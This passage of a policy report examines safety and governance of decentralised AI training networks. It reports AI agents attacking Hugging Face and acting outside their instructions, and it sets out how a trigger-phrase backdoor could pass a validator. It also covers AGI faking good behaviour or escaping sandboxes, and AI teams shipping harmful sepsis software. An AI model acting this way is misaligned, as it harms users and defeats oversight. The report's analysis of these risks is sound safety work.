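| Choice of data | Covenant | Prime Intellect | Pluralis | Each provider |
| Final tuning | Covenant | Prime Intellect's central nodes | Not part of the test run | Each provider |

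SingularityNET has the fewest central points of control in the table because it does not train one shared model. In a network that does, somebody has to choose a single set of data and decide which changes to the model to accept. So far, the organisers have always chosen the data themselves.

Admission rules can exclude people even from networks that don't require anyone's approval to join. The eight B200 GPUs needed for Covenant-72B would cost $280,000 to buy, at about $35,000 each, though a participant could rent them. Pluralis-8B was much cheaper to join, but most applicants never got in. Bittensor's top tier of validators, the root network, admits members by wealth, so when it is full, a newcomer with more stake replaces the member with the least.

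### Weights that nobody can take home

Pluralis wants the contributors to own a model jointly, which is hard to reconcile with publishing its weights. If anyone can download a model, contributors can't charge for access to it and have no obvious way to recover the cost of training. Long and colleagues therefore propose keeping the code and data open but preventing any participant from obtaining a complete set of weights.

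Agora splits the model into stages, but a participant could still assemble the whole model by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names, copying a different stage each time. To prevent this, the software keeps changing neighbouring stages in ways that cancel out.

Suppose one stage outputs 6 and the second multiplies it by 5 to get 30. The software picks a random number, 2, then doubles the first stage's output to 12 and halves the second stage's multiplier to 2.5, so the answer is still 30. Next it picks 3, which changes the output to 36 and the multiplier to 5/6, and the answer is again 30. A thief who copied the first stage after one change and the second stage after both would get 12 × 5/6, or 10, instead of 30.

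A real stage outputs a long list of numbers, so the software uses a random grid of numbers, *T*, and its inverse, *T*⁻¹. It builds *T* into the end of one stage and *T*⁻¹ into the start of the next:

output × *T* × *T*⁻¹ = output

The participants then discard *T*. After several changes, someone with mismatched copies would have to guess the product of all the grids in between.

Long and colleagues estimate the chance of a successful theft over *t* changes as about (*t* − 2) × (3*pR*)^*S*, where *S* is the number of stages in the model, *R* is the number of copies of each stage, and *p* is the thief's share of the nodes. With 20 stages, ten copies and 1% of the nodes, 3*pR* is 0.3. The chance is then about 1 in 29,000 over a million changes, which would take nearly a year at one every 30 seconds. Without the changes, the same thief could expect to collect all 20 stages within a few dozen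 reassignments.

In tests on models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, 10,000 changes had almost no effect on the predictions. Making one change every 30 seconds slowed a running model by 3% and training by 1.6%. A thief could still try to repair mismatched stages with more training, but this took at least 60% of the text tokens needed to train a model from scratch. The protection therefore makes theft expensive but not impossible, and nobody has shown how it performs on a model a hundred times larger.

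Contributors would have something closer to a share in a business than to an open-weight model. The network could sell access to the model and divide the revenue among them. But nobody could run the model privately, adapt it without the network's agreement or keep using it after too many nodes left, whereas anyone who downloads Covenant-72B can do all three.

Joint ownership also doesn't settle who sets the price or which requests the model refuses. The calculation assumes that no participant is large enough to hold every stage at once, but Pluralis had workers in every stage of the Pluralis-8B run and could have assembled the whole model. Pluralis would have to give up some of that role to ensure that no participant, including itself, could obtain the full weights.

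### Comparison with a company

Anthropic, one of the large laboratories, concentrates control openly. It filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, under a structure that gives ordinary shareholders almost no say, as Fortune reported that month. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their joint company. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

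Anthropic's seven founders, with a majority vote, are not obviously more powerful than the three people who hold the keys to Bittensor's blockchain. But it is easier to find out who controls Anthropic and how to challenge them, because the company had to describe the arrangement in a securities filing, including the conditions under which the founders lose control, and its directors have legal duties that a court can enforce. Bittensor's keyholders face no vote by TAO holders, and the Alliance's council had no fiduciary duty to the people whose crypto tokens it merged.

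Open networks have an advantage when contributors want to leave. Covenant took its methods with it when it left Bittensor, and anyone can still build on its model, whereas researchers who resign from Anthropic can't take Claude with them. Unextractable weights would remove much of that advantage, because contributors who left Pluralis after a dispute would have fragments of a model that no longer fit together.

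## Safety work without one responsible developer

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, paid for the tests and then decided to slow the release. In an open network, different people may do each of these jobs, or nobody may do them. However, critics have found serious gaps in the large laboratories' safety work too.

### What a large laboratory does in 2026

A laboratory tests a new model before release for dangerous abilities and for signs that it might act against its developer's wishes. Anthropic also publishes risk reports explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 report on AI automating research, and in a follow-up review it anticipated changes to Anthropic's public text. Outsiders can therefore influence how a company describes a risk, even if they have no say in what it releases.

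Testing only a finished model comes too late to catch some dangers. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model used inside a company might also run without permission or tamper with its successor long before it is released to the public.

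Evaluators want to observe AI development from inside the companies doing it. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access much like an employee's. Сизов's Ukrainian-language *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

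A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors, each with a narrower task:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
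- Transluce will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Several researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but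 thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He also quoted Apollo's terms, which allow OpenAI to remove evidence from a report if it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Anthropic's arrangement also has critics. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, because it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that inside access may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

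These worries are reasonable given the laboratories' recent record. According to Сизов, a new case of AI agents acting outside their instructions became public every week or two from late August to mid-October 2026. But in each case the public knew which company had to explain itself.

### The same work in an open network

An open network could do much of this work, but it would have to decide who does it and how to pay them. The table applies to a network that trains a model and then publishes the weights, as Covenant AI did with Covenant-72B.

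| Safety work | Who would do it | Who would pay | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | The organisers, or contributors who have the weights | The organisers, or the network through its crypto token | Only if everyone with a copy agrees to wait |
| Risk report | The organisers | The organisers | No, but it could persuade people to wait |
| Outside evaluation | Anyone who downloads the model | Charities, governments or the evaluators themselves | No, if it starts after publication |
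| Monitoring in use | Each company or person running the model | The same company or person | No, but they can turn away their own users |
| Delay or withdrawal | The organisers, before publication | Everyone who expected to earn from the model | Delay might work; withdrawal would not |

Stopping a release is difficult because contributors may already have the model. In the Covenant-72B run, every participant updated a full copy of the weights after each round. If Covenant had found a dangerous ability on the last day, it could have declined to publish the model, but any participant could still have published it. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone.

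Pluralis-8B was safer in this respect. No outside contributor held the whole model, so Pluralis could have withheld it. A network that prevented anyone from extracting its weights could also refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse, much as OpenAI can, but outsiders would lose the open weights that let them inspect a model.

Evaluation also takes a lot of skilled work. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI amounts to 24 months of one person's time, while the open project Marin has ten full-time staff. A network could pay testers in its own crypto token, perhaps through a Bittensor subnet for finding flaws. That would work best for flaws that a tester can demonstrate. If a tester reports finding nothing, a validator can't easily tell whether the tester searched carefully or didn't search at all. The people voting on the testers' pay might also own tokens that would lose value if the testers found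 a serious flaw. Large companies have a similar conflict of interest, which is one reason their critics want independent evaluators.

### What the training projects have published

Lidin and colleagues describe no safety tests in their account of how they trained and tested Covenant-72B. The 13 tests they gave the chat version all measure abilities such as answering science questions, solving maths problems and following precise instructions. They also describe no removal of dangerous material from the training data, no training to refuse harmful requests and no rules about how people may use the model. Developers can add safeguards to a model released under the Apache licence, although the licence lets anyone remove them.

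For the final tuning, the team kept only conversations with at least two messages and left out examples that showed a model's reasoning. The conversations came from open collections and covered chat, code, science and tasks for AI agents. Some may well contain refusals, so the chat version might turn down some harmful requests anyway, but without a test nobody knows how often.

The omission probably did little harm, since stronger open-weight models were already available. The precedent matters more, because a network that trained a much more capable model in the same way would publish the weights without knowing whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

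Pluralis-8B was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages that a program had selected for their educational value. This selection probably kept out much abusive text, but an educational page can still contain dangerous knowledge. Avraham and colleagues describe monitoring each node's GPU use, its connection, the size of its corrections and its success in averaging with others. These measurements would reveal a failing node or a training run that was going wrong, but not that the model had learned to deceive people.

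### Why prediction error is a poor guide to behaviour

Covenant's scoring system, Gauntlet, accepts contributors' changes that help the model predict text. A developer needs to know whether a change helps, because useless changes waste everyone's money. But a model that predicts text well can still behave badly.

One problem is that prediction rewards accuracy about whatever the text contains. A model that has learned to predict a page of instructions for making a nerve agent has learned something about how to make one. Gauntlet would give a better score to a contribution that taught the model this than to one that did not.

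The prediction error score is also measured too early, before post-training shapes which requests the model refuses. Two developers could start with the same base model and produce one assistant that refuses to write malware and another that writes it on request.

Deliberate sabotage is even harder to detect. Suppose an attacker wants the model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a particular phrase that occurs once in every 10 billion tokens of text. If the validator tests a contribution on a million tokens, the phrase has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing. Covenant-72B's training took about 6,200 rounds, so the phrase would appear in such tests 0.6 times on average over the whole run. Even if it did appear, one phrase among a million tokens would barely change the average error.

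Gauntlet also limits the size of each contribution, so an attacker could not change the model much in one round. But an attacker who was one of 17 accepted contributors would supply about 6% of the total change in every round. Honest contributors would do little to undo the sabotage if their own text never contained the phrase.

A validator could also, for example, reject any contribution that made the model more willing to help with a list of dangerous requests. Somebody would have to choose those requests, and the contributors would have to accept that person's judgement. The validator would have to keep the list secret, because an attacker could otherwise train the model to behave well on only those requests.

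### AGI made of many agents

Covenant-72B is at least a single model that someone can test. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers a future in which there is no such model. It argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are not generally intelligent individually but can together do what none could do alone. In its example of a financial analysis, one agent divides up the task, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs the calculations. SingularityNET's founders hoped for something close to this in 2017, and the paper cites Goertzel's work on the idea.

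*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that cost will push AI towards networks of cooperating agents, because most tasks don't justify the price of a leading model. Such a network might become an AGI without anyone noticing, since no developer would have built it as one or tested it before release. The paper suggests watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems beyond any single member, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together.

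Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, in the hope that each will catch some of what the others miss:

1. **Market rules.** Each agent has an identity tied to a verified legal owner. Before accepting a risky job it deposits a bond, which it forfeits if it acts maliciously. Automatic brakes slow or stop trading when activity suddenly surges.
2. **Standards for each agent.** An agent must resist manipulation, and authorised people must be able to interrupt it.
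3. **Monitoring.** Independent people, with the help of software, look for dangerous patterns. They keep the exact triggers secret, since agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them.
4. **Law and insurance.** Courts can assign liability for a group's actions, insurers charge more for risky agents, and taxes discourage any one group from accumulating too much computing power.

Under the market rules, agents also pay for harm they cause to others. If an agent fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant, every other agent's searches get slower and less accurate. The agent would therefore pay a high fee to add that text and a low one to add something new.

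SingularityNET already has a registry, ratings and an escrow contract, but the escrow mainly protects the provider. Under these proposals, the escrow would release a customer's payment only after a check, sometimes by an AI judge, confirmed that the work met the agreed terms. The identity rule would change the network even more, because people could no longer offer services under a pseudonym and the network, which is now permissionless, would have to approve its participants.

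The agents would also trade in a sandbox, a controlled environment with limited connections to the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes sandboxes by how easily activity passes in and out, and by whether people designed them or they arose on their own. A fully sealed sandbox would be the safest, but agents are useful only if they can affect the world outside. An older proposal, *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019), discusses other objections to sandboxes. An AGI might fake good behaviour until its release, or break out. Even an honest one might later change in ways that its early behaviour did not predict.

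Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can observe messages between agents more easily than the workings of one model. But somebody has to run the registry, the monitoring and the emergency stops. They acknowledge that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could take control of these and disable or misuse them. They also say that many of the proposed measures do not fully exist yet.

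Google DeepMind's institute returned to the idea in September 2026 with *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, in which Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggested that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents". In *Agent networks*, Neely (2026), who advises companies on AI governance, quotes their view that the intelligence of such a network will lie in the rules and procedures that connect its agents. Neely concludes that accountability must lie there too, and that a named person should own the whole system. A company can appoint that person, but in a marketplace like SingularityNET's, the journalist who ordered a summary used three services with three owners, none of whom was responsible for the combination.

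### When a team is less careful than one agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on what can happen when nobody is responsible for the whole of a job. The same job was given to a single AI agent and to a team of nine. In the team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each of eight coders, who could not message one another. All nine agents used the same Claude model and shared the same goals.

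In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that is fatal in this scenario if the program misses it. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so both goals could not be met:

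- Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.
- Staying within the budget means treating at most 14 patients, which misses at least half of the cases.

In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. Again they couldn't meet both goals, because the most popular articles were mostly false. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and setup about 30 times. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored on safety than the single agent did.

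| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of its copies will behave.

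To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task with Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Coders tended to stay within their own part of the job, even after seeing a harmful result that they would have dealt with if working alone. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have long studied it in bystanders who each expect someone else to help.

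Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, was more effective. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

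For the sepsis task, the table shows how many more cases each setup caught than the ordinary team, in percentage points. The last column shows how much of the gain remains after a statistical adjustment for testing, noticing and trying to fix the harm.

| Setup | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
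| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage, which is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility was the main problem in this task. The document worked differently, apparently by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the job. The evidence from the news task is weaker, because the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims. With Opus 4.1, teams with an added independent ethics lead wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did.

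All the models came from Anthropic, and the model that read the transcripts had information about how each run ended, which may have influenced its judgements. The agents also shared a goal, whereas in an open network they would have different owners, some of whom would profit from cutting corners. This could make the problem worse, although a mix of models might also detect more than nine copies of the same model would.

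The result is a problem for open networks because the remedy that suits them best, making everyone responsible for safety, did not work. The successful safety lead could change anyone's work, but in SingularityNET's marketplace nobody can change another provider's service. A training network could appoint a safety lead more easily, since its validator can already reject contributions, but this would add another powerful role for members to argue about.

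### Can outsiders make up for it?

Supporters of open development answer that many outsiders can do safety work that a network's organisers neglect. The best evidence is how easily outsiders can get access. Covenant published weights from intermediate stages of training as well as the final model, so a researcher can look for the point at which an unwanted behaviour appeared. METR had to negotiate for that kind of access at OpenAI, and got it for one training run. Open weights also let rivals test each other's models. For example, Covenant's team tested Consilience 40B without needing its developer's permission.

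Inspecting a model addresses only part of the problem. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Each user of a downloadable model chooses their own controls, and no evaluator can check them all.

Open weights also make **experiments easier to repeat**. Srinivasan and colleagues published their code, but repeating their experiment exactly requires Anthropic to keep offering the same models. A researcher who uses open weights can keep a copy. However, the open networks' models are much weaker than the leading ones, and some dangers may appear only in stronger models. A researcher who ran the sepsis experiment only on Sonnet 4.6 would have found a gap of one point and might well have stopped there.

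**Many reviewers** should in theory find more flaws than a few. If 50 people each have an independent 5% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. But if each expects the others to look and so puts in less effort, the individual chance might fall to 1%, and the chance that anyone spots the flaw would fall to 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. A single reviewer who knew the job was theirs and had a 60% chance of spotting the flaw would do better.

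Open-source software provides examples of both outcomes. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, a public program that protected much of the web's traffic, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. In 2024, someone hid a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, after spending more than two years earning its maintainer's trust. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine took half a second too long. Because he had access to the code, he was able to trace the delay to the back door before most users had installed it. An open network faces the same kind of attacker, but its reviewers have a harder job because nobody can read 72 billion weights the way a programmer reads code.

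Goertzel's answer to that problem is Hyperon, which lets users trace an agent's mistake to a stored belief and correct it, unless the error lies inside the agent's language model. This is an advantage over a language model alone, but someone has to look for the mistakes. Goertzel himself did not address two conflicting figures in Max's account of its own honesty test.

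## Laws written for large data centres, 2023 to 2026

The European Union and California both use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which AI models are subject to extra safety rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets it at 10^26. Covenant-72B, the largest internet-based training run published in 2026, would have needed 21 times as much computation to reach the EU threshold and 210 times as much to reach California's.

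Lawmakers mostly care about what a model can do, but nobody knows that for certain until the model exists. A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will use before starting it, and Kryś and colleagues describe computation as a rough proxy for a model's abilities. The largest runs have also needed big data centres, which are easy to find and belong to a few companies.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report large computing clusters to the US government. The order defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre, joined by connections of over 100 gigabits per second and capable of 10^20 operations per second, so a network of computers in people's homes could not qualify, however powerful it became. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

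### Where the thresholds fall

The table shows how much of each threshold the main internet runs used. Marin's model, which was trained on one central cluster, is included for comparison.

| Run | Training FLOP | Share of the EU threshold | Share of California's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.26% | 0.026% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Consilience 40B, first run | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9% | 0.29% |
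| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% | 0.48% |
| Marin 535B | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5% |

The EU also imposes lighter duties at a much lower threshold of training compute. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model counts as "general-purpose" if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, unless it is useful only for a narrow task. Consilience and Covenant-72B are above that threshold. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

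Open-source developers are exempt from the first two of these duties. To qualify, they have to publish the model's weights and details of its architecture, under a licence that lets others use, change and share the model, and they can't charge for access. Covenant-72B seems to qualify, but a model with unextractable weights, like the ones Pluralis wants to build, would not, because its weights would not be public.

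The exemption ends at 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It is unclear what protection against theft would mean for a network that planned to give the weights away.

SB 53 has no open-source exemption, but it places fewer duties on developers with less revenue. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the law's revenue test applies only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An open network that trained a model with over 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a report on the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Without that much revenue, it would not have to publish a general plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the law's fines would not apply to it. The revenue test is a sensible way to protect small companies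 from paperwork, but it works less well for a network, which could train a very large model on other people's hardware while earning almost nothing itself.

A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take 3.7 × 10^23 three years later, which is less than Covenant-72B used. Covenant-72B benefited far less than that, since it roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained with 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. But a decentralised network using the large laboratories' methods could train a fairly dangerous model without reaching either threshold.

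The investor David Sacks raised the opposite objection in October 2026. He complained that a draft bill written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Both objections could be right, because more companies cross the threshold as chips get cheaper, while better methods make the models below it more capable.

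### Who counts as the developer

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, even for free. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model made by several organisations is usually the coordinator, but could be the whole group, depending on the case. SB 53 applies to a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model.

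These definitions are easy to apply to the runs so far, because Covenant AI, Prime Intellect and Pluralis each started a run, chose the data and put their name on the result. If one of their models had exceeded the thresholds, a regulator would have known which company to contact.

The answer would be much less clear for a network with no such company. Suppose volunteers publish a training protocol, crypto-token holders elect the validators, 300 strangers supply the GPUs, and the finished weights appear in public storage. Four kinds of participant might be responsible:

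- **The protocol's authors** wrote the rules, but they may have had no idea what others would train with them. The AI Act's preamble says that people who publish open-source tools, other than general-purpose models themselves, should not have to meet the duties that apply along the supply chain. This suggests that writing the software would not be enough.
- **The validators** decide which changes enter the model, so they have more control over it than anyone else during training. Neither law mentions a role like theirs.
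- **The company behind the network**, if there is one, is the easiest to hold responsible. It may have started the run without doing any of the computation, and SB 53's definition also refers to the computing power that the developer "has used, or intends to use". A court would have to decide whether that includes power supplied by others.
- **Each contributor** did some of the training, but someone who supplied one three-hundredth of the computation could not have tested the model or stopped its release.

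The validators and whoever started the run seem the best candidates for legal responsibility, because they can do what the laws require. Making every contributor responsible would mainly discourage people from lending their computers. Responsibility could also fall on the first person to offer the model under their own name, but by then it might be too late to test the model.

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in finance. In 2023, a federal judge in California ruled that Ooki DAO, a trading platform run by votes of its crypto-token holders, was an association that regulators could sue, and fined it about $640,000. The judge ruled by default because Ooki DAO did not defend itself, although several outside groups had filed briefs opposing the regulator. A year later, another judge in the same district let a case proceed on the theory that the holders of Lido DAO's tokens had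 formed a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all of the group's debts. Several large investors alleged to have helped run Lido DAO remained as defendants. If courts treated AI networks the same way, people who vote on how a network is run could face more legal risk than people who lend it GPUs.

California's earlier AI bill, SB 1047, might have settled part of this, because its definition of a person included any "group of persons acting in concert". The governor vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability.

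### Detection and switching off

Kryś and colleagues are mainly concerned that decentralised training could let more people obtain dangerous abilities, would make large training runs harder for governments to notice, and might produce a system that nobody can switch off.

They expect abilities to spread partly because post-training, which brings out much of what a model can do, needs relatively little communication and so suits a network. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging the "marginal risk", meaning the danger a network adds to what people could already do without it. By that standard, Covenant-72B added very little risk. They think governments may not need to intervene if the networks stay well behind the leaders and society has time to develop defences.

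They argue that rules based on computation assume a government can detect where large amounts of it are in use. Training methods that need less communication weaken this assumption, whether the chips belong to one company or to hundreds of people. They don't claim to know how likely anyone is to exploit this.

Stopping a training run is fairly easy today, because every run described here depended on machines or validators that one organisation controlled. Stopping people from using a finished open-weight model is harder, but Kryś and colleagues point out that a government can still step in at the data centres that run it at scale. It could not do this if a peer-to-peer network ran the model on its members' computers. The problem would be worse if the model were an agent that could act by itself.

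In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. OpenAI could do this for GPT-6 Astra by turning off its servers. Pluralis could do something similar by no longer renewing the passes its nodes need. Covenant and Meta cannot shut down copies of their open-weight models, such as Covenant-72B, on other people's machines. If the rule were applied strictly to a more powerful model, it would in effect ban publishing the weights.

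### Why chips still matter

Decentralised training changes where the chips can be but doesn't reduce the number a developer needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect controls on chip exports to remain useful. Training methods also can't avoid some of the costs of the best chips, such as very fast memory, which often accounts for nearly half of the total. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export rules focus more on this memory and on the equipment that connects chips within a node, since both affect how useful a chip is for training.

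They also list three ways to make large runs easier to detect. Cloud companies could check who their customers are and monitor what kind of work their chips are doing, and manufacturers could build reporting mechanisms into the chips. All three were at an early stage in 2025.

An American export rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires certain buyers of advanced chips to screen customers who use those chips remotely. Applicants for an export licence must also list any remote users based in China, Russia or six other places, or owned by companies there. A buyer subject to this rule could hardly lend its chips to a permissionless network, because it would not know who was using them.

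In an open network, these remedies would work best on large contributors, because someone who rents eight B200s for a run like Covenant-72B's has a cloud provider that can ask questions, while a Pluralis-8B contributor with a gaming computer doesn't. Reporting mechanisms inside chips could cover both, but they would take years to reach most of the world's hardware, and many owners would object to a device that reports on them.

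### The case that it can wait

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can use computing power to regulate AI, argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that fears of decentralised training going undetected are overstated. They say only about a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity to train a leading model, even across several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of hardware. Connecting many sites well enough for such a run would also require laying cables, which is hard to hide.

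This argument is convincing for large companies that spread their training over several sites, which are the article's main subject. It doesn't cover networks that use ordinary internet connections, for which the article relies on Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, who thought the internet was too slow and unreliable for training a leading model. Epoch AI later concluded that the connections would probably be good enough and that the obstacle was instead a shortage of chips. Either way, such networks can't yet train a leading model, so the case for waiting still holds for pretraining.

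Reinforcement learning could weaken it, because strangers can share that work more easily, as they did for INTELLECT-2. If most of a model's ability came from this stage, a network might start with a free model and make it far more capable without a large data centre. INTELLECT-2 is poor evidence that this works. Kryś and colleagues cite an independent comparison in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they don't know whether the network caused this.

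The question of who is responsible would become urgent if a network greatly improved a strong open-weight model in this way, or if it trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. A capable network with no organiser would be a problem at an even smaller size, because the existing rules depend on finding someone to apply them to. Epoch AI makes the related point that if a rule works only when training happens in a large data centre, whatever a network can train is effectively outside it. Lawmakers have a few years to decide who is responsible before the answer matters much.

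### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

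| Proposal | What sets it apart | Main difficulty for an open network |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations evaluate models; no binding federal safety standards | Somebody has to arrange the evaluation |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing a model | Contributors may have the weights before approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and liability for harm to third parties | Somebody has to admit the evaluators and pay for the harm |

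All three target the most advanced models, so they would probably have little effect on networks at their present size. The requirements in the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of the act's sponsors said it focused on a "handful of companies". A network that trained a leading model would not fit that description well.

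The FRONTIER Act would be the easiest for a network to follow. Evaluators could download a model partway through training, as anyone could with Covenant-72B, so they wouldn't need to visit an office.

MONITOR's approval system would conflict with the way Covenant trains, because Covenant's contributors would already have the weights by the time a regulator refused permission. Either regulators would have to decide before training began, when nobody knew what the model could do, or the network would have to split the model into parts, as Pluralis does. Splitting the model would protect the approval process, but the weights would no longer be open.

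The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes fines and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". According to Hashim and colleagues, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A large company can pay such claims or insure against them. The organiser of an open network may have given its model away to strangers, and it earns nothing from their use of it. Publishing a powerful model could bankrupt the organiser if it were liable for everything those copies did, but exempting it might leave victims with nobody to sue.

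The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, or how much computing power and other resources go into them. A network with an organiser could obey such a limit by turning contributors away, as Pluralis did when it allowed only about 60 nodes at once. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the bill that December, most of these other measures would not have applied until mid-2028.

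### The November rule on remote access

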